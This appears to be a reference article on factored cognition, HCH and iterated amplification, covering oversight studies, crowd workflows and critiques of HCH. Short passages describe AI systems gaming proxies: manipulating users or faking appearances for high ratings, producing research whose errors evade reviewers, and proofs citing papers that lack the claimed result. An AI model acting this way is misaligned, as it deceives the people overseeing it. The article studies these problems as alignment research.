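# Factored Cognition, HCH and Iterated Distillation and Amplification: Dividing Thinking Between People and AI

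## Why tasks are divided among people and AI systems

Factored cognition, HCH and iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) are three related ideas in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems try to do what their users or overseers want. They concern questions so large that one person can't answer them, and often can't check someone else's answer. Each is a way to split such a question into parts that a person, or a model that imitates a person, can handle separately, and then combine the results. Researchers divide questions this way because of how machine-learning systems learn.

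### Where a training signal comes from

A machine-learning model improves through many small adjustments, each guided by a training signal that indicates how good the last attempt was. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by who or what can supply this signal. An algorithm can supply it for Go, because a program can use the rules to determine who won and score as many games as the training needs. Other tasks need a person to label a photograph, steer a robot by remote control or judge how well the robot did. Neither an algorithm nor a single person can supply the signal for tasks that Christiano and colleagues describe as "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy, advancing the scientific frontier and managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do such a task, or take in enough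 of the situation to tell whether an agent is doing it well.

Their table shows each of the three cases under two styles of learning. In supervised learning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it tries things out and learns to get a higher score, called the reward.

| | Signal from an algorithm | Signal from a person | Beyond human scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
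| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

In 2018 most machine learning fell into two of these six boxes, image classification and games, and Christiano and colleagues knew of no general method for the right-hand column. A city could in principle build the transit system and wait to see how well it works, but each data point would take about ten years. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples even for the small artificial puzzles in their paper.

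Two techniques cover most of the middle column. In imitation learning, a person demonstrates the task and the model learns to produce what that person would have produced. This requires someone who can do the task, and there is no obvious way for the model to become better than that person. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces several outputs, people say which they prefer, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those preferences. The first model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, so people do not have to rate every attempt. Feedback works for more tasks than demonstration because people can often recognise good work that they could not have produced. For example, a reader may reliably prefer one of two translations without being able to write either. The method stops working when people can no longer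 tell which output is better.

Beyond that point, people usually train the system on a proxy, something measurable that tends to accompany the real aim. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction ratings, which are easy to collect and may track long-term benefit to society reasonably well as long as nobody optimizes for them. A system trained hard to raise the ratings may instead keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high marks.

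Human approval in RLHF is a proxy too, because it stands in for quality. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) applies this to research that AI systems produce. Training on human feedback optimises such research to look correct to human judges, so the errors left in it will resemble the ones people miss. This argument is based on incentives rather than measurement. It doesn't assume that the model intends to deceive anyone, only that training removes the errors reviewers catch and leaves the rest.

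### How well people can check AI output

Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems at tasks that a person cannot judge unaided. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes its central problem. People most want AI help where expert human judgement is scarce or unreliable, but they need that judgement to know whether the help is good.

Their two studies put ordinary people in this position. In the first, 192 online participants answered hard two-option questions and could chat with GPT-4. The model alone got 75% of these questions right, and the participants knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read arguments the model had written for both answers. This helped on the questions where the model was wrong, but gave no advantage overall. In the second, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and then searched the web to verify them,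 some with research guidance from the model and some without. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

The GPT-4 version in these studies dates from June 2023, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems. Better evidence of the trend comes from the same paper, in which Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues. In that experiment, people working with a language model had beaten both people alone and the model alone. On the factual questions, participants who talked with the model for more than one turn did worse. Much of the benefit may have come from people answering what they knew themselves and deferring to the model on the rest. This strategy works only while people know things that the model does not.

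Research mathematics is a harder test of whether people can check AI work. In June 2026 Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave four AI systems ten research problems with unpublished solutions. Thirty specialists refereed the 39 attempted proofs, two or three to each proof. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. The referees repeatedly complained that the proofs covered routine parts in great detail and glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes by citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. A hurried reader would find such a proof convincing. The referees were able to reach verdicts, but it took 30 of them to judge proofs for ten problems, with no proof longer than twelve pages.

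Four months later, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts together. At First Proof's ratio of referees to proofs, checking them would require about 550 specialists. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that about half were unverified at release, and that within days OpenAI had withdrawn three over a sign error and revised fourteen. Those seventeen are a small share of the total, but they reflect only the problems found in those few days. Liu also reports that OSVerify, an AI checking tool, found mistakes that OpenAI's internal model had missed in eleven of the preprints. Liu's own group developed OSVerify and so has an interest in this result. The tool divides the checking between agents, with one proposing errors and another testing whether they are real.

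The ten results OpenAI released earlier, in August 2026, have held up better. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports no confirmed, substantive error that remains unresolved in the main results. It also notes that some gaps may remain and that human reviewers have not independently reconstructed every proof. All ten results came with certificates in Lean, a programming language in which a small program, the kernel, checks a proof step by step.

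Lean can replace the human checker, at least for the logic. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, worked out with the company's Claude model, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he released it as roughly 17 million lines of Lean code because a printed proof would be far too long for any human to check. By the next day, the organisation that develops Lean had run the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the result. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Fields medallist James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

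Lean moved this problem from the right-hand column of the 2018 table to the left, because an algorithm gave a verdict on it when no person could. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. Liu mentions a dispute over this point in OpenAI's September 2026 result on fluid flow. Nobody has a comparable algorithm for checking answers about transit systems or economic policy, where the value of an answer depends on forecasts and on what people care about.

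*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends the worry to AI agents, systems that take long series of actions on a user's behalf. It argues that reviewing only their outputs does not reliably catch their errors, so people need to supervise agents while they work. The proposals in the rest of this reference also involve overseeing the work itself, and they go further by arranging it so that a person can follow each step.

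### Dividing the work

*Factored Cognition*, a short guide from the research non-profit Ought, contrasts two ways to build an AI system. An outcome-based system learns end to end, and people supervise only its final results. A process-based system follows a breakdown of the task that people can understand, and people supervise each reasoning step.

Suppose a city has two designs for a transit system and wants to know which is better. Christiano and colleagues would have a person first ask how useful each design is, what it costs in total and what risks it carries. The question about cost splits into questions about construction, maintenance and disruption to the city during building. To estimate the construction cost, someone looks for comparable projects and estimates how this one differs. Splitting a task into subquestions whose answers help with the original is called decomposition, and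 the questions form a tree in which each question is a node. Questions near the bottom of the tree are small enough for one person to answer and another to check. Further up, a person has to weigh the answers against each other. This involves both facts and value judgements, such as how much a shorter journey for one district is worth against a higher fare for everyone.

People organised work this way long before they had computers. Human computation means organising people's small judgements as the steps of a larger computation. The modern use of the term dates from Luis von Ahn's 2005 doctoral thesis, which defines it as using "human processing power to solve problems that computers cannot yet solve". Quinn and Bederson (2011), in *Human Computation*, draw two criteria from the literature that followed: the problem is one that a computer might someday solve, and the system directs what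 the people do. They exclude Wikipedia by the second criterion, because its contributors choose which articles to write. Law and von Ahn (2011), in *Human Computation*, trace the practice back to when "computer" was a job title. Human computers followed a sheet of explicit instructions, and sometimes two of them did the same calculation independently and a third person compared the results. In 1938 one project in the United States employed more than 450 people with no mathematical training to produce tables. Paid crowd workers on the internet later took over this role.

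Collective intelligence, a wider notion than human computation, is the ability of a group to solve problems, which may exceed the ability of its members. Thomas Malone's definition, which Quinn and Bederson quote, is broader still and covers any "groups of individuals doing things collectively that seem intelligent", such as families, companies and armies. Law and von Ahn distinguish human computation by its explicit control. Somebody decides in advance what the pieces are, who gets them and how they fit together, whereas in most collective intelligence a large part of the outcome depends on how people happen to coordinate and compete. They treat this as a matter of degree, since collective efforts such as Wikipedia also have rules. Law and von Ahn count all human computation as collective intelligence. Quinn and Bederson disagree slightly, because they allow that a lone translator working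 on demand as part of a mechanised service is doing human computation without a group.

Factored cognition applies the controlled version of group work to reasoning in general. Ought defines it as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning tasks "into many small and mostly independent tasks". Whoever handles one piece does not see the whole. HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers a question by consulting copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. Nobody could run it, but it gives a definite picture of what one person's judgement might achieve with practically unlimited help. Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA) is a method for training a model to approximate HCH. A person works with several copies of the current model (amplification), a new model learns to give that team's answers directly (distillation),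 and the two steps repeat with the new model in place of the old.

Factored cognition is a hypothesis about tasks, HCH is an ideal, and IDA is a training method. Both HCH and IDA depend on the hypothesis. If hard questions can't be divided into smaller ones, a tree of copies will do little better than one person. The team in IDA will then do no better than a single copy of the model, and the model will have nothing to learn from it. Christiano and colleagues say their key assumption is that a person can coordinate several copies of a model to do better than one copy.

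| | Who decomposes the question | Who answers the pieces | Who judges the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factored cognition | A person, a program or a model | Separate people or models, each with one piece | Whoever asked the subquestion and has to use the answer |
| HCH | The person at each node | Copies of that person | The same person, when combining the subanswers |
| IDA | A person, perhaps later the model itself | Copies of the current model | The person, through the way they combine the subanswers |

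## Crowd workflows made of people only

Between 2010 and 2017, researchers in human-computer interaction built a series of systems that divided complex work among people hired online. No AI did any of the work. Software handed out the tasks, passed each person's result to the next person and assembled the product. The early systems used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where employers post small tasks and workers choose which to do. In early 2010, the most common payment for a task was three cents. The workers had no shared training, couldn't consult each other and stayed for a few minutes at most, so these experiments are a fairly hard test of how much people can accomplish by combining small pieces of work.

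### Soylent: find, fix, verify

*Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) describes an add-in for Microsoft Word that sends parts of a document to workers on Mechanical Turk. The writer selects a passage, and the workers shorten it, proofread it or follow a request the writer has typed. Their edits then appear in the document.

Bernstein and colleagues found that simply giving each worker a paragraph and asking for a better one didn't work. After dealing with 8,809 workers over 2,256 tasks, they estimated that roughly 30% of results on open-ended tasks were poor. Some workers did as little as they could. One of them, asked to proofread an error-filled school essay on *Of Mice and Men*, corrected a single letter. Others did too much, like the worker who was asked to reword one phrase and put ten synonyms in a row into the sentence. Workers also added mistakes, such as calling the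 novel a movie, which anyone building on their text would have inherited.

Their remedy, Find-Fix-Verify, splits the edit into three stages with different people. For shortening a paragraph, it works like this:

| Stage | Workers | What each worker does | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 6 to 10 per paragraph | Marks phrases that could be shorter | $0.08 |
| Fix | 3 to 5 per phrase | Rewrites the phrase and says whether it could go entirely | $0.05 |
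| Verify | 3 to 5 per phrase, none of them from Fix | Flags rewrites that have poor grammar or style, or that change the meaning | $0.04 |

Software sends a phrase on to Fix if at least 20% of the Find workers marked it, and drops a rewrite if most of the Verify workers flagged it. At the end, it looks for the combination of surviving rewrites that comes closest to the length the writer wants.

Find and Fix are separate because a lazy worker who can choose which problem to solve will pick the easiest. If someone else has already chosen the phrase, the lazy worker must fix it or do nothing. The split also lets the software match up several people's edits to the same phrase, which it couldn't do if each of them rewrote the whole paragraph. Fix workers can read the full paragraph but edit only the marked part, which limits what overeager workers can change. Verify is separate so that nobody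 votes for their own work, and because Bernstein and colleagues had the impression that workers are better at judging suggestions than writing them.

The workers shortened five test texts to between 78% and 90% of their original length. Shortening a paragraph cost $1.41 on average: $0.55 to find about two phrases, $0.48 to rewrite them and $0.38 to check the rewrites. The median working time over all three stages was just under two minutes, but the median wait for workers to accept the tasks was 18.5 minutes.

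The checking was less reliable than the design suggests. Bernstein and colleagues examined the grammar of all 126 proposed rewrites and found 37 ungrammatical ones, or 29%. The Verify workers removed 19 of these and let 18 through. They also removed 15 rewrites that were fine, so they made 33 errors in total. Accepting every rewrite unread would have produced 37 errors, which is hardly worse. This comparison is a little unfair to the checkers, since losing a good rewrite matters little when there are others for the same phrase. Checking did lower the share of ungrammatical rewrites, but only from 29% to about 20%.

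Voting did better in proofreading, where the Verify workers picked the best correction. Of 62 suggested corrections, 28 were ungrammatical, yet the winning suggestions fixed 29 of the 33 errors that the Find workers had located. Most of the uncorrected errors were ones the Find workers had missed, 16 of the 49 in the texts. Word's grammar checker found only 15 of the 49, but the two sets of errors were largely different, and together the workers and the software flagged 82%.

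Some mistakes came from the division of labour. One technical sentence described two parts of a numerical key and named each one in parentheses. A worker shortened the first half by cutting the name, and another shortened the second half by cutting the description. Each cut was reasonable alone, but the two halves no longer matched. Fix workers could vote to delete a phrase but couldn't repair the sentence around the gap, which left stray capitals and punctuation.

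Soylent's third function let writers compose their own instructions. Ten office staff and students and one of Soylent's designers wrote requests for five kinds of job, such as changing a passage to the present tense or finding a picture to go with it. On average 88% of the workers understood the request and made an honest attempt, and about 71% returned flawless work. Requests with two requirements caused trouble. Workers asked to find a picture and show that its licence allowed reuse often only found the picture. Anyone who breaks up a large question has to write instructions like these for every piece.

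### CrowdForge and Turkomatic: workers who divide the task

Soylent's designers decided in advance how to split an edit, while CrowdForge, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, leaves part of that decision to the workers. It has three kinds of task, with names borrowed from a method for spreading computation over many machines. In a partition task, a worker divides the job into parts. In a map task, one or more workers process each part. In a reduce task, a worker merges the results.

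One worker outlined an encyclopedia article about New York City, with headings such as "getting there" and "neighborhoods". For each heading, several others each submitted one fact with its source. Another worker turned the facts under a heading into a paragraph, and the software put the paragraphs in order. No one wrote the whole article, and the outline was the only overall plan. Five articles produced this way took an average of 36 tasks and cost an average of $3.26 each.

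For comparison, eight workers each wrote an article alone for $3.05. Other Mechanical Turk workers then rated all the articles on a five-point scale for facts, language, structure and personal preference. The divided articles averaged 4.01 and the individual ones 3.75, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). The Simple English Wikipedia entry, written by volunteers in basic vocabulary, got 3.95. The divided articles were also longer, at 658 words against 393, and varied less in quality. In Carnegie Mellon's release *Crowd workers are not online Shakespeares* (2011), Aniket Kittur, one of the system's builders, admitted that "none of these articles is going to win any awards" but thought they mattered because they showed that crowds could do creative work at all.

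It isn't clear how much of this advantage came from dividing the thinking. Many people could write a decent page about New York, but few would do it for three dollars. A second trial makes this explanation more plausible. Workers filled in a table comparing family cars, one cell at a time, in 54 tasks for a total of $3.70. When the researchers offered the same job to individuals for more than the whole group had earned, nobody completed it, although a person with a free afternoon could have. Decomposition made up for a lack of patience here, but factored cognition depends on it enabling people to do work that none of them could do alone.

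Like any tree-shaped workflow, CrowdForge was also vulnerable to mistakes near the top, which affect everything below. One article about New York suffered because a single worker wrote a bad outline and everyone after that worked from its headings. CrowdForge then tested a fix on a different subject, the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, by collecting 20 outlines and having 20 more workers each combine the best elements of three. Raters comparing an original outline with a merged one preferred the merged one 61% of the time. Merging also eliminated the worst outlines.

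The hardest trial was to turn a scientific paper about an experiment on how social influence makes songs popular into a newspaper story. With help from two journalists, the researchers broke the job into 31 subtasks, which took 262 worker judgements and cost about $100. At first they gave workers the paper and asked for its most important point, but this was too much for one task. Workers did better with just the abstract and an example of a good opening paragraph from another story. Four raters, including a professional journalist and the paper's first author, scored the openings from 1.25 to 6.25 out of 7. Descriptions of the research method scored 4.4 at best. None of the texts mentioned one of the paper's important findings, that nobody could predict which songs would become hits. The first author said that many professional reporters had missed it too, and the journalist thought that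 lay readers might care less about it.

In these trials a researcher still chose the sequence of stages, and CrowdForge could not decide during a job that a part needed further splitting. Turkomatic, a 2012 system, left that decision to workers, who broke a job into smaller tasks for other workers. This is closer to the tree that factored cognition requires, in which whoever receives a question decides how to divide it, but it also requires much more of each worker. Valentine, Retelny and colleagues review crowd systems of this period in *Flash Organizations* (2017) and note that workers who have to plan new steps often lack the context to plan them well. The resulting changes can be inconsistent or illogical.

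One person can be given the overview, but the job can then be no larger than that person can manage. Campus Technology's *Research Project Mixes Humans and Machines for Better Crowdsourcing* (2016) describes a later prototype by Kittur and others, the Knowledge Accelerator, that tried to do without such a person. Software combined what workers had found so far and based new assignments on it, so the plan could develop while each worker handled only a small piece.

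### The case against fixed workflows

In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (2014), Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues kept the fixed sequence but used expert workers, arguing that software development and design need deep knowledge that is hard to break into tasks anyone can do. They hired professionals from oDesk, an online market for freelancers, and linked their jobs into a chain. Each job, called a block, specifies its input, its required output, the skills it needs and who is responsible for it. To turn a rough sketch into a working app, a designer makes a mockup, a usability researcher lists its faults, the designer revises it, a programmer builds the app, the usability researcher tests it on users and the programmer revises it.

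Because blocks have standard inputs and outputs, a whole team can serve as one block in a bigger plan. Retelny and colleagues combined nine teams to produce a website for online courses and three animated lessons, for $3,801. Each block is several hours of work, far more than a Mechanical Turk task, and workers can talk to each other and see the full timeline.

In a controlled experiment, three flash teams and three self-managed teams built the same party-planning app. All six teams had the same file-sharing and chat software, but only the flash teams got the sequence of blocks.

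| | Flash teams | Self-managed teams |
|---|---|---|
| Working time, mean | 13 h 2 min | 23 h 47 min |
| Working time, range | 11 h 2 min to 14 h 13 min | 14 h 30 min to 29 h 20 min |
| Elapsed time, range | 17 h 16 min to 24 h 10 min | 12 h 24 min to 37 h 3 min |
| Cost, range | $212 to $365 | $322 to $613 |

All six teams produced acceptable apps. Every flash team worked fewer hours than any self-managed team, although a self-managed team finished first in elapsed time. Retelny and colleagues report p = 0.05 for the difference in hours. This is the lowest value their test could have produced, because there are only twenty ways to divide six teams into two groups of three. The experiment is too small for a reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

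How the teams worked may be more informative than the averages. Members of self-managed teams invented work while they waited for a colleague. They also divided the job badly, for instance by testing the early mockup on users but never testing the finished software. The freelancers were experienced and highly rated, yet they did better with a plan that someone else had drawn up. Decomposing a job well seems to be a separate skill, which people can lack even when they are good at the individual tasks.

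A plan written beforehand only helps if its author can foresee the work. Designing an app from a sketch is routine for professionals, who have done it many times. When Valentine and colleagues tried flash teams on more open-ended goals, the teams kept failing because nobody could divide those goals fully in advance. The researchers compare a fixed workflow to an assembly line, which repeats the same tasks, roles and dependencies.

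Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine turned this experience into a general objection in a 2017 paper, *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*. They argued that the goals of complex work change as people do it, because they learn things partway through that make the remaining steps wrong. According to 1Cademy's study notes on the paper, *Implications for Future Design (How Crowdsourcing Workflows Constrain Complex Work)* (2021), it concludes with a call for balance, since workflows handle unpredictable situations poorly but still provide important structure.

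Valentine and colleagues responded with flash organisations, which replace the sequence of tasks with a hierarchy of roles. They modelled these on film crews and disaster response teams, whose members often haven't met but know what a camera operator or a team leader does. Any worker can propose a change to the plan, such as a new task, a later deadline or an extra role, and the person responsible higher in the hierarchy accepts or rejects it. Programmers coordinate changes to shared code in much the same way. If the project needs a new skill, the software advertises the role and hires someone while the work continues.

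Three flash organisations worked on product design, software and a game. They added teams when plans changed, and one trained specialists in medical privacy rules because none were available on the market. These cases show that strangers can do such work under this arrangement, but three cases are too few to show how often they would succeed.

The arrangement gives up a central feature of factored cognition, because information flows up to a leader who makes decisions knowing the state of the whole organisation. If a job grows too large for the leader to take in, it has the same bottleneck that the Knowledge Accelerator was meant to remove. The objection to fixed workflows doesn't strictly apply to HCH, where a person can choose each new question after reading the answers to earlier ones. But that person would still have to divide the work well without seeing all of it, which ordinary crowd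 workers found difficult.

### Language models in the workers' places

Designers of AI systems have since reused these workflows with language models as the workers. In a chain, the output of one call to a model becomes the input of the next, much as a Fix worker receives a phrase from the Find step. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) analyses 107 papers to map what designers of such workflows want and which tactics they use to get it. Soylent's text shortening is one of its examples. Some tactics work with both people and models, such as collecting several answers to the same request to get more creative results.

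Some of the reasons for a crowd workflow's design don't apply when a model replaces the people. Soylent separated Find from Fix largely because people paid per task look for the easiest way to finish, and a model isn't paid. The voting relied on ten strangers being unlikely to make the same mistake, but one model may well repeat a mistake across ten answers.

Language models have also made it harder to hire a crowd made only of people. A worker paid by the piece can paste the task into a chatbot and submit the reply. Soylent's Verify stage would not detect this, because it only checks the quality of the text. Repeating these experiments with unaided people would now require supervising how they work, which is hard to do with anonymous workers earning a few cents a task.

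## A person who consults copies of themselves: HCH

Crowd workflows had to make do with careless strangers and small budgets. HCH, the imaginary tree of copies, removes both limits.

### The definition

Paul Christiano described HCH in January 2016, in a short post that he republished in 2018 as *Humans Consulting HCH*. A person called Hugh has a machine that answers questions. When he asks it a question Q, it replies exactly as Hugh would reply to Q if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself who has the same machine. If H(Q, M) stands for the answer Hugh gives to Q when he can put questions to M, then HCH is an M that satisfies

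M(Q) = H(Q, M) for every question Q.

Christiano called HCH his best way to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", roughly what someone would conclude with far more thought and help than anyone actually gets. He added that it had plenty of problems.

Richard Kennaway, commenting on the post, pointed out that if Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect copy of Hugh must do the same, so the process never stops and nobody does any work. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that this only happens if Hugh passes the question on unchanged. Hugh can instead answer whatever he can and split up whatever is too hard. If he is asked to prove a conjecture, he might see that it would follow from three smaller results and ask about each separately. The copy who receives one of these may split it again, or may see the proof and send it back. The copies are identical but behave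 differently because they receive different questions.

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* works through the small example of 351 × 5019. It shows only what the person at the top sees. The table adds one way the helpers could have reached their answers.

| Who | Question | Subquestions | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person at the top | What is 351 × 5019? | The three questions below | 1,761,669 |
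| Helper A | What is 300 × 5019? | What is 3 × 5019? (15,057) | 1,505,700 |
| Helper B | What is 50 × 5019? | What is 5 × 5019? (25,095) | 250,950 |
| Helper C | What is 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5019? | None | 1,761,669 |

The person at the top can't write the question for helper C until A and B have replied. Helper C adds three numbers and can't tell that they come from a multiplication. Nobody does a hard calculation, but the person at the top has to see that it is useful to split 351 into 300 + 50 + 1.

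### How large the tree gets

In Ought's version each person has 15 minutes. If everyone asks b subquestions and the tree extends d levels below the top, the number of people is

1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1).

With five subquestions each and ten levels below the top, this comes to 12,207,031 people and about 3 million hours of work. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 1,500 years to do it. Four-fifths of the people are on the bottom level. One more level would bring the total to 61 million people.

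The definition also assumes that Hugh's clock stops while he waits for a reply. Otherwise, everyone below him would have to finish within Hugh's 15 minutes. If each person could ask all five questions at once, the tree would take 2 hours 45 minutes and involve twelve million people. If each person had to wait for one answer before asking the next question, it would take about 348 years. HCH proper has no depth limit, so real systems can only approximate it.

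Even a finite tree's abilities are hard to estimate. The commenter cousin_it asked Christiano to name the hardest problem that ten levels of people could solve if each had one day and ten questions. That tree has 1,111,111,111 people, whose days add up to about three million years. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to go from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies could pass around references to material too long to read. He added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter objected that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what the people in the tree would do all day. No experiment has come near the scale needed to test Christiano's guess.

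### Versions that someone could build

Christiano also defined three variants that use an existing system in place of perfect copies.

| Variant | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| HCHᴾ | A prediction algorithm P predicts what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ |
| max-HCHᴬ | A reinforcement-learning algorithm A looks for the output that a human would rate highest after consulting max-HCHᴬ |
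| HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ | A market predicts what a human would say after consulting HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ |

HCHᴾ differs from P's prediction of HCH. To predict HCH itself, P would have to guess the output of an infinite tree that nobody can observe. For HCHᴾ, researchers can show a real person P's current answers, record the person's answer and train P on it, much as IDA does. Christiano expected HCHᴾ to make worse predictions but to be easier to implement. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, another version of his post, draws a similar distinction for reinforcement learning. An algorithm that maximised the score HCH would give its output seems much more likely to act well than max-HCHᴬ, but conventional methods can't train such an algorithm because nobody can supply HCH's scores.

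Christiano hoped that the variants would be as capable as the systems inside them and follow the person's enlightened judgement. They can't be more capable than those systems, and he didn't know whether they would be equally capable. He suspected that max-HCHᴬ probably could match them, and that the predictor and the market probably couldn't. A plausible reason is that a predictor has to output what a person with helpers would say, even when the algorithm could have found something better. The reinforcement learner only needs the person to recognise a good answer. But it searches for whatever the person will rate highly, which is the weakness of human feedback that HCH was supposed to help with.

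Christiano was equally unsure whether the variants would stay faithful to the person. Hugh makes the system safer but less capable if he refuses to act on advice he can't understand, while trusting his helpers lets him use more of their advice, including any that is bad. Christiano left open whether a prudent person could make the system both safe and capable.

### Weak and strong HCH

Researchers now call the 2016 version weak HCH. Each copy receives a question as text, returns an answer as text and plays no further part. This limits the tree to material that fits in a message. For example, a person with 15 minutes can't read a list of a million items, so they can't be asked to sort it.

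Christiano later introduced strong HCH, which gets around the limit with pointers, labels that stand for data. In Ought's notation, Hugh can ask for "[300] * [5019]", and his helper sees only "#1 * #2". The helper can open either label to see the number or pass it on unopened. For example, they might ask someone else whether #1 equals 1. If it does, the product is #2, and the helper can return that label without reading the number it stands for. A label can also stand for a whole book. Opening it shows a sentence and a second label for the rest, so people can work through the book together without anyone holding more than a few lines.

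Labels can also stand for consultants. Suppose Hugh asks a copy for the size of an American football field and then wants to know about a soccer field. In weak HCH he would have to start again with a new copy, but in strong HCH he can send a follow-up to the same one. Each reply creates a new version of the consultant, and the old versions stay available, so Hugh can go back to one and try a different question. He can also hand two consultants to a third and ask for a debate between the two.

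Real people can't return to an earlier state of mind, so Ought gives the written record of the conversation to a different worker, who continues from there. Anything the first worker understood but didn't write down is lost.

### What such a tree could compute

In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger used complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory they need, to work out what weak and strong HCH add to one person's ability. He modeled the person as an algorithm that can solve any problem in the class P and nothing harder. A problem is in P if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the question, such as its square or cube. He then assumed a perfectly trained model and looked for strategies the person could follow to guarantee correct answers.

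| Arrangement | Class Hubinger showed it can reach | What the class contains |
|---|---|---|
| A model that imitates one person without helpers | P | Problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Weak HCH, first result | PSPACE | Problems that need only polynomial memory, however long they take |
| Weak HCH, corrected result | EXP | Problems a computer can solve in exponential time |
| Strong HCH | R | Every problem that some program is certain to settle eventually |

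These results are lower bounds, so HCH might be able to solve harder problems. In the proofs, people simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one cell at a time. In the first proof for weak HCH, each person receives the whole tape, carries out one step and sends the new tape to the next copy. Because every message contains the whole tape, the tape has to stay reasonably short, which limits the result to PSPACE. In strong HCH, people pass pointers to the tape instead, so each person looks only at the current cell and the tape can grow without limit.

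Hubinger's correction, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, keeps the messages short without pointers by making each question about a single moment in the computation. One question might be which state the machine is in after i steps, and which symbol it is reading. To answer, a person asks for the state and symbol after i − 1 steps and for the symbols immediately to the left and right, then applies the machine's rule. At step 0 the answer is known. The step numbers can be enormous and still fit in a message, because a number as large as 2¹⁰⁰ has only 31 digits. However, each question leads to up to three about the previous step, so copies in different branches repeatedly work out the same facts.

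The results describe how ability grows as questions get longer, which is only loosely related to what people can do. Multiplying a trillion numbers is in P, for example, but no person could do it. No real model is perfectly trained, either. The results also assume that somebody already has the right program. The people in the proofs follow its rules one step at a time and don't need to know what it is for, so the power of such a tree doesn't come from their judgement.

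This matters more for some uses of HCH than for others. As a model of computation, HCH only has to be consistent and powerful, and Hubinger's results concern only this use. As a definition of enlightened judgement, it has to give answers that match what people mean by someone's best considered view. As a target for AI training, it has to be safe, capable and practical to approximate. The main objections to HCH affect these uses differently.

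### More than one solution

The equation that defines HCH may have many solutions. If Hugh always passes his question on unchanged, the equation becomes M(Q) = M(Q), which every possible machine satisfies. In the comments on Christiano's post, cousin_it gave a more sinister example, in which the machine returns a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. This would satisfy the definition, because the machine would correctly predict what Hugh says after using it.

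There may also be no solution. If Hugh contradicted whatever the machine told him on a yes-or-no question, no fixed answer could match his. If the machine flipped a fair coin to choose, its answer and Hugh's would have the same odds of being yes, but the result would hardly count as his enlightened judgement.

Christiano agreed that HCH is not uniquely defined unless the chains of questions end. He said that if a bad solution exists, researchers have to rule it out and shouldn't count on a training method to find the good one.

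Limiting the depth restores a single answer. At depth 0, Hugh answers alone. At depth 1, he can consult the Hugh of depth 0, and at depth n he can consult the Hugh of depth n − 1:

HCH₀(Q) = H(Q, no helper), and HCHₙ(Q) = H(Q, HCHₙ₋₁).

Rafael Harth proposed a similar construction for HCHᴾ in the same comments, with one round of training for each level. A brainwashing message can no longer exist just because it reproduces itself, since someone near the bottom, working with little or no help, would have to come up with it first. The repair works well for HCH as a model of computation but less well for HCH as a definition of enlightened judgement. A finite tree still depends on an arbitrary number of levels, and the answers needn't converge as that number grows. For example, the Hugh who contradicts his helper would switch between yes and no with each added level.

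Even a unique answer might not address the question. Suppose Hugh cares deeply about the world and knows that people will act on what he says. If he is asked about a detail of tax law, he might decide that a cure for a disease would help readers more, and reply with that instead. A definition of someone's enlightened judgement about a question should yield an answer to that question. Hugh could promise to stick to the subject, but then the result would depend on whether he keeps his promise as well as on his good judgement.

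### Whether understanding survives the division

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had suggested HCH's recursive name, wrote the best-known critique of it, *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, published the critique in 2018 with Christiano's replies inserted between the paragraphs.

Yudkowsky started from a point he expected both of them to accept, that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. He compared HCH with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols, and his replies convince people outside that someone in the room understands the language. Searle argued from this that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Yudkowsky held instead that the whole room can understand Chinese even though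 the man doesn't. But then the man has no influence over what the room says, and couldn't use it to order the food he likes. Likewise, good people operating the parts of a machine can't make the machine good if none of them knows what it is doing.

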